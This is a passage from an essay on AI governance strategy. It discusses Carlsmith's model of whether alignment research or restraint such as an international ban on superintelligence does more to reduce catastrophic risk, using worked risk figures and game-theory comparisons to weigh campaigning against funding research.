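Successful alignment research could be a bigger problem than the exemptions, because it could make rushing more attractive. In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent. If alignment research cut both figures by four-fifths, to 2 and 10 per cent, rushing would add only 8 percentage points instead of 40. A ruler who would not accept 40 points of added risk for a chance to dominate the world might accept 8.

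Carlsmith compares the original situation to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter does best by cooperating as long as the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. Partial success in alignment could turn the stag hunt into something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. It would make a rush by both countries less dangerous for everyone, but it might also lead them to rush when waiting would be safer still.

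This is a reason to negotiate enforcement and a way of sharing the benefits before the research succeeds. It is a poor reason to prevent the research, because a ban that depended on people staying ignorant would be very dangerous when it failed.

### Alignment needs restraint too

Sceptics who rely on technical work alone have a similar problem. If AI systems did most of the alignment research and made it ten times as fast as in the best column of the first table, cutting the danger from 50 to 5 per cent would take about 2.3 years. At that rate, a company that used all of a six-month lead for safety would reduce the danger only to about 30 per cent before its rivals caught up.

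Carlsmith thinks the time available matters even if AI does most of the research. Some people admit that humanity might survive only by slowing down, yet oppose slowing down. He writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in the cases where survival does require slowing down.

Everyone who could build the system would also have to use the finished method. If four companies used it and a fifth skipped it to save three months, the fifth could still cause the catastrophe. The commenter on Casper's essay compares this to virology, where some researchers study potential pandemic viruses outside the laboratories with the strictest containment. It would be absurd to conclude that inventing those laboratories was a waste of time. Some people should improve the containment and make it cheaper, while others campaign for its use or for banning the most dangerous experiments.

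So both sides have to concede something. Restraint postpones the danger if alignment isn't solved, but alignment research may finish too late or go unused without restraint. Only someone who expected alignment to be easy, or the race to be slow, could think restraint unnecessary.

### Where should people put their effort?

Even if the world needs both, individual donors and researchers still have to choose. Some campaigners think people worried about AI should work almost entirely on an international ban. Carlsmith associates this view with Yudkowsky and Soares, though he notes that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported research into how models work internally.

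In the model's terms, MIRI's leaders think *s* is close to zero and will stay there until enhanced researchers raise it. They plan to secure years of delay first and make progress on alignment later. They disagree with Carlsmith mainly about the order of the work, since both want alignment solved before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Carlsmith accepts that someone highly confident that humanity will survive only with a decades-long ban should focus more on securing one, but he thinks nobody should be that confident. Technical work could determine whether humanity survives if there is no ban, if a ban lasts only a few years, or if alignment turns out to be easier than MIRI expects. It can also help the campaign for a ban by producing evidence of danger that politicians find hard to dismiss.

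There is still a good case for moving more people into campaigning. Carlsmith observes that restraint is an especially political problem, and that AI labour may help less with it than with technical research. If AI systems take over much of that research, additional people may be more useful in political work. Casper, who would prioritise government capacity, transparency and disaster preparedness, adds that AI companies benefit when the public sees safety as a technical problem, because the companies then seem best placed to solve it.

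The commenter who disagreed with Casper thought the field had already shifted. MIRI had left technical alignment for governance, and the commenter guessed that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours was steering people towards governance and outreach about as much as towards technical work. Casper replied that he was mainly addressing the leading AI companies and their allies, who he thought focused on alignment more than its usefulness justified.

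The choice between campaigning for a ban and funding research depends on how much extra effort on each would lower the danger. Suppose that research cuts the danger by 10 per cent a year, and that developers will build superhuman AI in one year unless a ban gives researchers ten. The danger is then 45 per cent without the ban and 18 per cent with it. A campaign that raised the chance of a ban from 5 to 10 per cent would lower the expected danger by about 1.3 percentage points, while spending the same money to make research a tenth faster would lower it by about 0.5 points. But if the campaign raised the chance of a ban only to 6 per cent, it would lower the danger by less than 0.3 points, and research would be the better use of the money.

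Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. In a comment on *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, a volunteer lobbyist reported that, with no background in machine learning or politics, they had persuaded a member of Congress to privately support a ban and a state legislator to introduce an AI transparency bill. That suggests campaigning can achieve more than many researchers assume, though one politician's private support falls far short of a treaty with China.

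People's skills also limit how easily they can switch between alignment research and work on bans. An expert on neural networks may be a poor lobbyist, and an experienced diplomat would probably add little to a laboratory. The case for working only on bans is therefore strongest for funding and for people early in their careers, who can still choose either path. It is much weaker for an alignment researcher whose work is going well, because that work would still be needed even if a ban succeeded.
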